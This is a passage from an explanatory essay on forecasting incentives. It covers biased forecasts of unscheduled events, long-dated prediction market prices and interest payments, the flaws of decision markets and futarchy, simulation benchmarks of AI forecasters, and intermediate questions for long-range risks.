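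For each forecaster they fitted one straight line for scheduled events and another for unscheduled ones, showing how the frequency of events rose with the stated probability. With perfect calibration the slope would be 1. On average it was 1.07 for scheduled events and 0.129 lower for unscheduled ones, with a standard error of 0.012. The subject weights hardly mattered, since the difference was 0.131 without them. The fitted lines imply these average forecasts:

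| How often the events happen | Average forecast, scheduled | Average forecast, unscheduled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |
| 90% | 89.1% | 100.4% |

The impossible last figure comes from fitting a straight line, but the pattern is real. Unscheduled events happened at most 90% of the time, however confident the forecasters were. Hoga and Lehmann estimate that forecasts of these events would have been at least 3.5% more accurate if they had been as well calibrated as forecasts of scheduled events.

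They had to leave out 35 questions to avoid a selection effect that Lehmann (2025) describes in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. Suppose someone gives each of 1,000 events a 10% chance of happening within ten years, and is exactly right. After two years, about 20 have happened and the rest are unresolved. Anyone who scores only the resolved questions at that point will find that events with a 10% forecast happened every time, so an honest and accurate forecaster will look wrong because the scoring was done too soon.

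Thirty-five questions had deadlines after August 2024, when the data end, and were in the data only because the event had already happened. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. These questions made up 1.7% of the total, but including them raised the measured frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. That would have hidden part of the overestimate the test was meant to detect.

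### Impatience or honest optimism

The test shows that forecasts of unscheduled events were too high, but it is much less clear that dishonesty was the reason. Forecasters may sincerely expect events to happen sooner than they do. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that their data can't distinguish a preference for early rewards from a cognitive bias that affects the same questions.

Hoga and Lehmann favour impatience as the explanation because of the 197 questions that could be settled early only as "no". One asked whether Germany would win the 2018 football World Cup, which a defeat in any round could settle as "no" but only the final could settle as "yes". Impatient forecasters would be expected to report probabilities that are too low on such questions, and on average the reports were lower than for scheduled events that occurred equally often. Hoga and Lehmann think it implausible that a cognitive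 bias would reverse direction depending on whether the possible early answer was "yes" or "no".

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the 197 questions were about sports competitions, and Hoga and Lehmann considered them too few and too similar for the full analysis. More importantly, some cognitive biases would reverse when the question is reversed. Someone who sincerely expects a rocket to reach orbit sooner than it will gives too high a probability that it gets there by December, and too low a probability that it doesn't. The check is therefore evidence against a general habit of leaning toward "yes", but not against a mistaken belief about how fast things will happen.

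The size of the effect is also hard to explain by ordinary discounting. Half of the forecasts in the data were for no more than 118 days ahead. At 5% a year, a score today is worth only 1.6% more than a score in 118 days, so a forecaster who believes 30% has reason to report at most 30.3%, but the fitted lines show a gap of 3.5 percentage points at that level. The most confident forecasts are even harder to explain, because a forecaster who believes 90% would report 99% only if they valued an early score at least 11 times as much as a late one.

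Hoga and Lehmann suspect that their results understate the problem, because people like to be honest, some may not know how the scoring works, and most long-range questions had not resolved in time for the study. Website points may also lose their appeal much faster than money in a bank. But if impatience were the main cause, forecasts made further from the deadline should be more biased. When Hoga and Lehmann kept only each person's first forecast on a question, the slope difference was 0.124, and when they kept only the last, it was 0.115. The gap between the two is in the expected direction but well within the margin of error.

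Another possible cause is a flaw in the scoring. When a question is answered early, Metaculus now averages in zeros for the time after the answer. Without those zeros, users could gain by starting with a high forecast and lowering it later. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) said an overhaul had fixed "a concern with how early resolutions are treated". If that was the same flaw, it could have affected only the beginning of the data, which run from 2015 to 2024.

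An experiment could distinguish impatience from sincere optimism by giving the same questions to two randomly chosen groups, paying one as soon as the answer is known and the other on a fixed date. Impatience would raise forecasts only in the first group, whereas sincere optimism would raise them in both. Hoga and Lehmann call for a broadly similar controlled experiment.

### The price of a worthless contract

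Delay is costly in a prediction market because traders pay for their contracts upfront and could have invested the money elsewhere. Suppose a market sells "Yes" and "No" contracts on whether an event will happen within ten years. The correct contract pays $1 at the end, and everyone knows the event won't happen. A "No" contract will certainly pay $1, but if a bank pays 4% a year, a deposit of 67.6 cents will also grow to $1 in that time. Traders have no reason to pay more than that for "No", so the price of the worthless "Yes" contract can reach 32.4 cents before betting against it earns more than the deposit.

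If "Yes" trades at 20 cents, for example, "No" costs 80 cents and earns a profit of 20 cents over the decade, which is about 2.3% a year. An informed trader leaves the price alone and puts her money in the bank. The ceiling falls as the deadline approaches, to about 18 cents with five years left and 4 cents with one. (Someone still has to be willing to buy "Yes" for it to trade at such prices, perhaps for the thrill of a long shot.)

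Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out which traders avoid such a market. Let *p* be the price of "Yes", *q* a trader's probability for the event, and *b* what $1 invested elsewhere would grow to by the time the contract pays. Buying "Yes" is better for her than investing elsewhere only if *q* is above *pb*, and buying "No" is better only if *q* is below 1 − (1 − *p*)*b*. At 4% a year for ten years, *b* is 1.48. If the price is 50 cents, everyone who puts the probability between 26% and 74% does better by not trading.

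The model predicts that prices will drift toward 50 cents. When "Yes" is cheap, "No" is expensive, so betting against the event ties up more money than betting on it, and more of the traders who would have pushed the price down stay away. When "Yes" is expensive, more of the traders who would have pushed the price up stay away. The model assumes that traders hold their contracts to the end, although in practice they can sell early. Selling early helps a trader who expects the price to correct soon, but whoever buys from her will then have to wait.

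When an event has no scheduled date, delay also creates a bias toward the answer that can pay out early. Suppose a trader gives an event a 50% chance of happening within ten years, with every date equally likely, and can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A "Yes" contract that pays $1 is worth about 41 cents to her because it may pay soon, while the matching "No" contract is worth 34 cents because it can't pay until the ten years are over.

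### What long-dated prices show

Page and Clemen tested their prediction on more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets. Prices were reasonably well calibrated near the end of a contract, but further away, unlikely events were overpriced and likely ones underpriced. For contracts with more than 100 days to run and prices near 20 or 80 cents, the errors were between 4.7 and 10.9 percentage points, according to the summary by Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*

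*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) supports this with more recent data from 4,273 markets. When prices are treated as probabilities, the average Brier score is 0.032 for contracts within 30 days of settlement and 0.107 for those more than 180 days away. The gap alone is weak evidence, because people know less about distant events, so even the best possible forecasts of them would score worse. The better evidence is that events happened more often than the prices of long-dated contracts implied, and that adjusting those prices for the delay removed much of the error.

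### Paying interest on positions

An exchange can invest traders' money so that it earns a return while they wait for an outcome. *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (Antweiler, 2012) proposed that the operator put traders' cash into a diversified portfolio suited to each trader's attitude to risk. The two largest exchanges have since adopted simpler versions. Kalshi began paying 4.05% a year on cash and open positions in October 2024, and the rate has since fallen to 3.50%. Polymarket offers 4% on selected markets "to keep long-term pricing accurate" (*What are we doing?*). The most distant of these markets concern the 2028 US elections, a few years away.

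If the exchange pays 3.5% interest and a bank pays 4%, a trader loses only half a percentage point a year by betting against the event, and the price ceiling for the worthless ten-year contract falls from 32 cents to about 5. That would be a great improvement for most questions, but prices would still be too imprecise to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% one.

The interest is also less secure than bank interest, because both exchanges calculate it on the market value of the position. As Maresca points out, a trader who pays $500 for contracts that then lose half their value earns interest on only $250, and loses everything if the market resolves against her. Some traders would also prefer the stock market's higher returns.

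When Maresca wrote in February 2026, the payments were too recent to test on real long-dated contracts, so he simulated the market with AI traders. In each of 400 sessions, ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 traded a contract on an event whose true probability was either 5% or 95%. Each copy saw a different sample of 200 random draws from that probability. The contract resolved in either four days or two years, and traders could put spare cash into a safe asset paying 4% a year or a risky one with an expected return of 10%. In half of the sessions, positions earned 4% interest.

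| Setting | Average error of the final price | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 75% |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 17% |
| Four days, interest | 2.0 points | 74% |
| Two years, interest | 2.1 points | 62% |

Without interest, the longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error, and interest removed about 83% of that increase. In theory, the bias should have been about 6 points. Participation changed more strikingly, and Maresca thinks the extra money may matter more than the small gain in accuracy, because thin markets are easier to manipulate.

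Maresca suggests that earlier studies mistook genuine uncertainty about distant events for mispricing. Such uncertainty can explain a poor Brier score, but not the miscalibration that Page and Clemen found, because prices can be well calibrated however uncertain the events are. Human traders may also be less careful than the simulated ones, which Maresca told to maximise their final wealth. He also dropped the most cautious traders after trial runs in which they hardly used the market, so the participation figures cover only traders willing to take some risk. The results are good evidence that interest brings money into a two-year market, but weak evidence about a fifty-year one.

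### Four ways to remove the bias

Hoga and Lehmann discuss four remedies for forecasts of unscheduled events and find drawbacks in all of them.

One remedy is to stop rewarding forecasters, but removing their reason to misreport this way also removes their reason to put effort into forecasting. Rewards are also hard to eliminate. Most forecasts on Metaculus earn only points, and if Hoga and Lehmann are right about the cause, points were enough to distort those forecasts. A commentator whose prediction comes true next month will get credit for it then, even if nobody scores forecasts.

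Another option is to correct the forecasts afterwards. If people who say 79% are right 70% of the time, a reader can treat 79% as 70%. This works whether the cause is impatience or sincere optimism, so long as the new questions resemble the old ones. But Hoga and Lehmann don't expect the size of their effect to carry over to other settings, and long-range questions are very different. The correction also fails for small risks, because their fitted line would turn any forecast below about 4% into a negative probability.

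A third remedy is to make the reward grow at the rate at which the forecaster discounts it. This would remove both the bias and the loss of effort, but the client has to know the forecaster's discount rate. In the earlier example, the event has a 10% chance of happening within ten years. If the reward grows at 5% a year, a forecaster who discounts at 10% still does best by overstating the risk, at 12.4%. One who discounts at 2% gains from waiting, and so does best by understating the risk, at 8.8%. Interest on market positions has the same weakness, since one rate can't match every trader's discount rate.

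Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy is to evaluate every forecast on a fixed date. The client asks whether China will have invaded Taiwan by 1 January of some year, rather than when it will invade, and pays nobody before that day even if the invasion comes earlier. Rewards for either answer then arrive at the same time, so the bias disappears. To learn about timing, the client can ask the same question for several dates and pay for each answer when its date arrives. This gives less detail than a full forecast of the timing, but more dates give more detail.

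Asking for probabilities at several dates also solves the problem of scoring forecasts too soon. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published probabilities of large earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. In 2019 an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the forecast probability of one above 6.7 was less than 10%. Lehmann argues that nobody can fairly score these forecasts before 2038, because the earthquakes that have not happened may still come. If the Survey had published a separate probability for each year, anyone could have scored the forecasts up to the present.

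Paying forecasters on a fixed date doesn't stop them from enjoying early praise or being sincerely optimistic. It also delays payment for a correct "yes", which could otherwise be paid early. For a question about 2076, a fixed date removes a forecaster's reason to lie about the answer, but at a discount rate of 5% she still values the reward at only 9% of its face value.

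## Questions about what would have happened otherwise

If a government orders people to wear masks during an epidemic, officials can count the deaths that follow, but nobody can count the deaths that would have followed without the order. The case for the policy depends on the difference between those two numbers.

One way to hold forecasters to account is to ask them for the expected deaths under each policy, then score only the forecast for the policy the government adopts. But this rewards forecasters for answering a different question from the one the government cares about, and they can sometimes gain by misleading the government about which policy to choose.

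### Conditional, causal and counterfactual questions

A conditional question asks what to expect if we learn that a policy is in force, while a causal question asks what to expect if somebody imposes the policy whatever the circumstances. Statisticians write the conditional probability of *Y* given *X* as P(*Y* | *X*) and the causal one as P(*Y* | do(*X*)), where "do" marks an intervention. A counterfactual question asks how things would have gone, given what actually happened, if somebody had acted differently.

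The answers can be very different. Suppose an epidemic is equally likely to be severe or mild, a mask mandate cuts deaths by 10% in either case, and governments are more willing to adopt one when the epidemic is severe:

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government adopts a mandate | 80% | 20% |
| Deaths without a mandate | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 360,000 | 90,000 |

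If 80% of the epidemics with a mandate are severe, expected deaths given a mandate are 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 90,000 = 306,000. Only 20% of the epidemics without a mandate are severe, so expected deaths without one are 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 = 160,000. Anyone who reads these forecasts as a comparison of policies will conclude that the mandate causes 146,000 additional deaths.

The mandate in fact saves 25,000 lives on average, because a government would expect 225,000 deaths if it always adopted the mandate and 250,000 if it never did. The counterfactual answer differs again, as it uses what people learned afterwards. If the epidemic turned out to be severe and 360,000 people died under a mandate, the mandate saved 40,000 lives.

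In *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Alexander (2021) credits this objection to Ezra Karger, Tetlock and two colleagues, who in the same paper also had forecasters estimate the effects of COVID-19 policies by another method. A proper scoring rule doesn't help, because it rewards forecasters for reporting 306,000 and 160,000. A forecaster who gave the causal answers instead would be 81,000 too low on average when there was a mandate and 90,000 too high when there wasn't.

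The problem arises even when severity and policy are only weakly linked. If governments adopted mandates in 55% of severe epidemics and 45% of mild ones, expected deaths would be 238,500 with a mandate and 235,000 without one, so a policy that saves 25,000 lives would look slightly harmful.

Asking about severe and mild epidemics separately solves the problem in this example, since the forecasts become 360,000 against 400,000 and 90,000 against 100,000. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that forecasting researchers suggested building causal forecasts this way, by combining many conditional ones. Suppose someone asks whether a Democratic election victory would hurt the economy. A bad economy might cause both the victory and later economic trouble, so the forecaster has to consider the earlier economy, wars and anything else that affects both the election and the later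 economy. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

This approach still depends on including every important common cause. Also, only one of the 1,024 combinations will occur, so the forecasts for the other 1,023 cannot be scored.

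### Decision markets and futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. In the simplest version, traders bet on an outcome under each of several policies, and the decision maker compares the prices before choosing. Hanson also proposed futarchy, a form of government that would use such markets. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy if the market forecast of welfare was higher with it than without it.

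The operator has to void bets on the rejected policy, because nobody will ever see its outcome. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) illustrates this with a contract on whether Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, will come out against the sweetener aspartame. Someone who buys the contract for 12 cents gets the money back if Dynomight keeps the pseudonym. If Dynomight gives it up, the contract pays $1 if the blogger has come out against aspartame and nothing if not.

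The refund is what makes the price a conditional forecast. If *X* is the condition, *Y* the event and *c* the price, a buyer's expected profit is

P(*X*) × [P(*Y* | *X*) − *c*].

This is zero when *c* equals P(*Y* | *X*), however likely the condition is. (A less likely condition reduces the profit from correcting a wrong price, just as a less likely check reduces the reward for research.) The price is therefore an estimate of P(*Y* | *X*), which may badly mislead a government that wants to know what its policy would cause.

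People have made this objection to futarchy repeatedly. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) describes an imaginary society that uses futarchy and makes the wrong choice in an American presidential election. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) compares conditional markets to observational studies, in which people who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't. By Dynomight's own account, the post didn't convince anyone.

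The strength of the objection depends on what traders know. If hospitals publish their admissions before trading ends, traders can tell whether an epidemic is severe, and the prices will imply 360,000 deaths with a mandate and 400,000 without. Traders then learn nothing more about severity from the government's choice. The prices will still be distorted if officials have data that traders haven't seen, or will receive new data between the end of trading and the decision. A futarchist government could reduce the problem by letting its own officials trade and by acting on the final prices at once.

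### Profiting from the choice

Even if traders and officials know the same things, a trader may gain by lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher market forecast of making a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3.

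The market pays her for how much she improves the forecast for the chosen option. If she reports honestly, the company picks wind, whose forecast she hasn't improved, and she earns nothing. If she reports that wind has no chance, the company picks solar. She has improved the solar forecast from 2/3 to 1/3, which earns her an expected 2/9 of a point under the scoring rule. She loses nothing for her false report about wind because the operator voids that market. The company ends up with a project that she believes has a 33% chance of success instead of one with a 40% chance.

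Experts have an incentive to lie because they are paid for correcting the market's errors. An expert who knows that the market's forecast for solar is too optimistic wants the company to invest in solar, because otherwise she can't be paid for correcting it.

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* warns about people who propose projects to organisations that issue a crypto token. Traders bet on what the token will be worth if the organisation passes a proposal and what it will be worth if the organisation rejects it. The post describes several ways a proposer can push the first price above the second without creating equivalent value for token holders. It concludes that a robust version of futarchy needs human reviewers to keep some proposals out.

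### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting in a decision market requires the decision maker to give every option some chance of being chosen. If an option can't be chosen, two experts who disagree only about that option will expect the same score from any given report, so no payment rule can make both of them prefer to tell the truth.

The chance can be tiny if the company divides each payment by the probability of the option it took. As with random checks, the larger payment makes up for the smaller chance, so the expert expects the same reward as if the company could try every option and score every forecast.

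Suppose the company gives the option that looks better a 99% chance and the other a 1% chance. If the expert is honest, wind becomes the favourite and solar has only a 1% chance, but if the company chooses solar, her score on it is multiplied by 100. Her correction therefore still earns her an expected 0.01 × 100 × 2/9 = 2/9 of a point. Lying about wind no longer increases that amount, and it lowers her expected score in the wind market, where she can now receive a score too, by 8/25 of a point. Honesty is therefore her best strategy.

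But as with rare checks, the stakes are a problem for anyone who dislikes risk. If each point is worth $100 and the company draws solar, the expert wins about $6,667 if the project loses money and owes the same amount if it makes a profit.

Randomising can also remove the distortion in the epidemic example, provided that the government really does choose by lottery. Suppose it publishes the odds, with an 80% chance of a mandate in a severe epidemic and a 20% chance in a mild one. Dividing by those odds makes up for the fact that mandates are more common in severe epidemics, and the weighted average of deaths with a mandate becomes

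0.5 × 0.8 × (360,000 / 0.8) + 0.5 × 0.2 × (90,000 / 0.2) = 225,000.

The same calculation without a mandate gives 250,000, so the comparison now shows the true saving of 25,000 lives. This doesn't work when a government adopts mandates under political pressure, because nobody knows the probabilities to divide by. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) write in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* that decision markets may fail to reveal causes partly because a health measure may be politically possible only when many people are dying.

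A government would find the lottery hard to defend. Taking the worse option 1% of the time would cause an average of 250 extra deaths per epidemic. If the draw selected that option in a severe epidemic, the minister would have to accept 40,000 additional deaths to keep the forecasters honest. Chen and colleagues concede that the threat of choosing a bad option is "possibly noncredible", and if traders expect the minister to ignore the draw, their incentive to be honest disappears. Lowering the chance to 0.01% reduces the expected loss to 2.5 deaths but raises the multiplier on payments to 10,000.

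The lottery is much easier to accept when the options look about equally good or the decision is minor. But if a government randomises only its minor decisions, that doesn't give forecasters an incentive to be honest about the important ones.

### How serious is the flaw?

Hanson (2025) replied to Dynomight in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that basing prices on random decisions solves the problem. Traders would get refunds unless the government had made the choice by lottery, so they could learn nothing about the state of the world from the choice. In 2022, Dynomight had suggested committing to randomisation, so the two agree on a remedy. They disagree about whether a system that needs it has a minor flaw or a fundamental one.

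If the government decides one policy in a thousand by lottery, a trader who studies a single policy and ties up her money in its market has a 99.9% chance of getting only a refund. One answer is to run 1,000 markets at once, announce that only one, chosen at random, will count, and let traders use the same money in all of them. This makes better use of their money, but the government still has to carry out the random decision in the market that counts.

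*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* makes the stronger objection that futarchy confuses ordinary prediction markets, which don't affect what they predict, with markets used to make decisions. It also argues that no payment scheme can both reward causal knowledge and let anyone act on it. This goes too far, because Chen and colleagues' proof only rules out always acting on the forecasts. A government could act on them 99% of the time and still give traders a reason to be honest.

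A decision maker who can't accept any randomness could ask one expert for a recommendation and pay her a share of the result, as Chen and colleagues suggest. The company might give its adviser 5% of any profit. She would then want the company to choose the better investment, and it could always follow her advice. A health ministry could reduce an adviser's pay for each death, so she would have a reason to recommend the mandate if she expects it to save lives. No one would need to know what would have happened otherwise to work out her pay.

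However, most of that adviser's pay would depend on luck. In the epidemic example, severity changes the death toll by 270,000 or 300,000, while her advice changes it by 10,000 or 40,000. The scheme also works with only one adviser, and it gives her no reason to reveal how much better her choice is than the alternatives.

### Rerunning history in a game

Researchers can save a computer simulation, change one thing and run it again, so they can score answers that can't be checked in real life. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, used this method to study how people learn from the past. Analysts reviewing a failure often claim that a different approach would have prevented it. IARPA wrote in *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* that there had been little research on how accurate such claims were.

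Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the programme's first round, in which four teams competed. One team was made up of superforecasters, and the control group was made up of students training to be intelligence analysts. Research companies ran the other two. One, Raytheon BBN, recruited members of the public in Dayton, Ohio, selected them with intelligence and personality tests, and led them through eight steps that alternated between working alone and in groups.

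Over a year, 30 superforecasters answered 100 questions about four simulations, including a pandemic and the strategy game *Civilization V*, in which computer-controlled empires compete. For the game, they received a report on one match and had to say what would have happened if something had been different. In one match, the Inca had become by far the strongest empire by turn 500, and the forecasters had to judge whether this would still have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. The researchers could find out by rerunning the game many times.

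The superforecasters could also study 50 practice games, each with six empires. Before reading a report, Karger, then a doctoral student on the team, used those 300 examples to work out how often each outcome occurred. His teammate Elaine Rich, a retired pharmacist, began by condensing a 57-page report into about 200 words. They estimated how much the river mattered only after taking these steps.

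Tetlock, who helped lead the team, explained the restrictions in 80,000 Hours' *Philip Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything* (2019). Forecasters could look for correlations in the practice games, but they could not use machine learning or change the game and rerun it themselves. This put them in roughly the position of an analyst studying real history. Tetlock reported that some people who knew a lot about the game forecast poorly, while others who knew little about it did reasonably well with simple statistical rules.

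Quartz attributes the superforecasters' success to combining such base rates with the details of each case. IARPA credits the programme with improving analysts' ability to learn lessons from the past, but its summary gives no accuracy figures, so it is hard to judge how much the methods helped.

The scoring also measured something slightly different from what a historian asks. Averaging many new runs shows how a dry river affects the Inca's chances in general. A historian wants to know how a dry river would have changed the match that actually took place, with all its other accidents unchanged. In the epidemic example, the corresponding figures are 25,000 lives saved on average and 40,000 saved in an epidemic known to have been severe.

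### AI systems on conditional questions

By November 2026, AI systems matched or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they found conditional questions harder. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these. According to Alexander, the systems didn't seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. Experts he spoke to thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions but expected it to improve gradually. The institute was preparing a new test.

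The first version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) revived the idea behind FOCUS using Freeciv, a free game modelled on *Civilization*. AI models received a report on a match at turn 60 and answered questions about later turns. For causal questions, the researchers copied the saved game, changed one thing, such as switching an empire's government to a republic or giving it 500 gold, and played the copy forward.

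After being told about the change, nine models all made forecasts that were closer to what happened in the altered game than their original forecasts were. The improvements in Brier score were small, between 0.013 and 0.062. The researchers also checked how one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, handled different conditions. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when they added a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was the switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, worse than if it had answered 50% every time.

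The outcome of a single run also depends heavily on luck. So in an expanded *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed each saved position 1,000 times and compared forecasts with the share of runs in which the event happened. If that share is *q* and the forecast is *f*, the error is (*f* − *q*)², which leaves out the part of the Brier score that even a perfect forecaster could not avoid.

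Researchers tested 24 models on conditional questions in the strategy game Freeciv by asking for a forecast, revealing a true fact about later turns, and asking again. When the fact should have moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they often moved it by the wrong amount, and on average the second forecast was no better than the first. Only seven models' forecasts improved overall.

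Most of the models' error came from misjudging the game itself, not from misunderstanding conditions. Their average error after learning the fact was 0.119, while a forecaster who ignored the fact but knew the true probability of the event beforehand would have had an error of 0.015. None of the models did better than a simple base rate from other matches, which also ignored the fact and had an error of 0.064.

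The models handled a causal question about vaccination better. The researchers simulated epidemics in four populations of 5,000 people and asked the models how many people would catch the disease if 25%, 50% or 90% received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that didn't account for the vaccine, and their average error was about a quarter of the baseline's. More capable models tended to do better. However, when there was no vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat a forecast made from the same report using standard epidemic equations.

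Vaccination may have been the easier task because its effects are well known, whereas the effects of becoming a republic in Freeciv depend on the game's rules and on what the other empires do. The results may also understate what the models can do, since the researchers used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could. Some errors may have been unavoidable, because the models received a written report while the true probabilities came from the full saved game.

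### From the game to the world

Tetlock called whether skill at *Civilization V* carries over to real policies "the really big question". He pointed out that in both the game and the world, many causes affect one another, some moves can't be undone, and chance plays a part. Alexander makes a more modest argument for Freeciv, which is that real forecasting is harder, but the gap between a forecaster's skill on ordinary questions and on causal ones might be similar in both settings.

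Some evidence suggests that ordinary forecasting skill carries over to such questions. Lee and colleagues found that models' rankings in their simulations agreed closely with two leaderboards for real-world forecasting (correlations of 0.90 and 0.86) but only weakly with a third (0.37). Much of this agreement may reflect general ability, because a more capable model is likely to do better on almost any test. After the researchers adjusted for this, the correlations were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and the uncertainty range for each included zero.

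They also found the same mistake in the game and in historical records. A forecaster gives outcomes a 75% chance of falling at or below her 75th percentile, so outcomes should exceed it about a quarter of the time. In Freeciv, outcomes exceeded it 56% of the time at 150 turns ahead. When models forecast American measles cases from 1928 to 1962, outcomes exceeded it 82% of the time at 20 weeks ahead. This is good evidence that a simulation can reveal a real weakness, but it concerns ordinary forecasts, not causal ones.

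Skill at answering causal questions may transfer less well from games to the real world. Editing a saved game specifies an intervention exactly, whereas a government could "defund the police" in many ways, with different effects. Freeciv's empires also follow fixed rules, while real opponents adapt. Researchers could test how well the skill transfers by using randomised trials, which measure the average effect of a real policy or treatment. They could ask the same forecasters to predict unpublished trial results and the effects of changes in a game, then check whether those who did well on one did well on the other.

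Even if the skill transfers, a simulation can only help a government choose whom to ask. A superforecaster with an excellent record in Freeciv still has no financial reason to work out what a mask mandate would have done, because nobody can ever score her answer.

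## Scoring intermediate questions instead

Intermediate questions resolve soon and are chosen for their bearing on a question that resolves late or never. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking about the global temperature in 2040 when the question of interest is how many people climate change will kill or displace by 2100. The temperature forecast can be scored sixty years sooner.

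A client can use intermediate questions for three purposes, and each depends on a different assumption:

- **Finding skilled people.** She scores forecasters on questions that resolve soon, then asks the best of them about the distant outcome. This assumes that skill at near questions carries over to distant ones.
- **Gathering evidence.** She waits for the answer and revises her own estimate of the distant outcome. This assumes that she knows how strongly the two are linked.
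- **Rewarding updating.** She pays forecasters for changing their long-range forecasts by the right amount when the answer arrives. This assumes that someone can work out the right amount before the distant outcome is known.

A question can be useful for one purpose and useless for another. For example, a question about next month's election may help identify good forecasters while providing no evidence about the risk of extinction.

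### A warning sign and two forecasters

Suppose a forecaster called Nora thinks that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening this century, and that a warning sign has a 30% chance of appearing by 2030. If the sign appears, she will raise the probability of the catastrophe to 25%. Her two possible forecasts have to average out to 10%, so without the sign her probability must be

(0.10 − 0.30 × 0.25) / 0.70 ≈ 3.6%.

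A second forecaster, Omar, also gives the sign a 30% chance and the catastrophe a 10% chance, but he thinks the two are unrelated. His forecast of the catastrophe will stay at 10% whether or not the sign appears by 2030.

A client who scores both forecasters on the sign will give each a Brier score of 0.49 if it appears and 0.09 if it doesn't. Because their scores are identical, the client can't learn who is right about the link between the sign and the catastrophe, and neither forecaster has a reason to study it. Someone who thought the sign made the catastrophe less likely would get the same score.

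Uncertainty about the link also makes the sign less useful as evidence. If the client gives Nora and Omar equal weight, the sign's appearance should raise her estimate from 10% to 17.5% instead of 25%.

Forecasters can test whether an early sign predicts a later outcome when the same sequence of events happens many times. A bank, for example, can count how many borrowers default after missing a payment. No such record exists for human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose tournaments built around early warning signs, but they concede that "no one yet knows how fast predictive links will fade" over longer periods.

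### Measuring how informative a question is

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock illustrate good and bad intermediate questions with invented forecasts about AI. The good question is whether AI will do well on a hard programming test by 2030. If it does, the chance that the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045 is 45%; otherwise it is 10%. The bad question is whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series, because the chance of that growth is 15% either way.

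McCaslin and colleagues measure this with the value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to improve her logarithmic score on the distant question by learning the answer to the near one. Let *p* be her present probability of the catastrophe and *q* her probability after learning the answer. If *q* is right, reporting *q* instead of *p* improves her expected score by

*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

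The value of information is the average of *D* over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is. For Nora, *D* is 0.092 if the sign appears and 0.030 if it doesn't, so the value is 0.3 × 0.092 + 0.7 × 0.030, or about 0.049. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.325 to her, so learning whether the sign appears is worth about 15% as much.

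Dramatic signs often do badly on this measure because they are unlikely. If a sign would raise Nora's probability to 90% but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing, it provides about 0.5% of what the oracle would.

The measure depends entirely on what the forecaster already believes. The sign worth 15% of an oracle to Nora is worth nothing to Omar, and the calculation can't show which of them is right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest another measure, the Evidence Ratio, which is higher when the sign makes a large difference to the average forecast and when forecasters agree about what each answer would imply. A sign that divided Nora and Omar would score lower on this measure, but forecasters can also agree on a link that doesn't exist.

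### Building conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would be informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction.

Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and would greatly raise that probability. The interviewee chose the best one and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for later dates. The answers form a conditional tree, a diagram that branches at each event, with a probability of extinction at the end of each branch. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

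Turning the suggestions into scorable questions took a lot of work. One expert's worry about AI systems taking over administrative decisions became a question with several precise thresholds, including AI freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The team wrote 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used these quick answers, along with rankings by colleagues who stood in for the experts, to choose questions for a longer survey.

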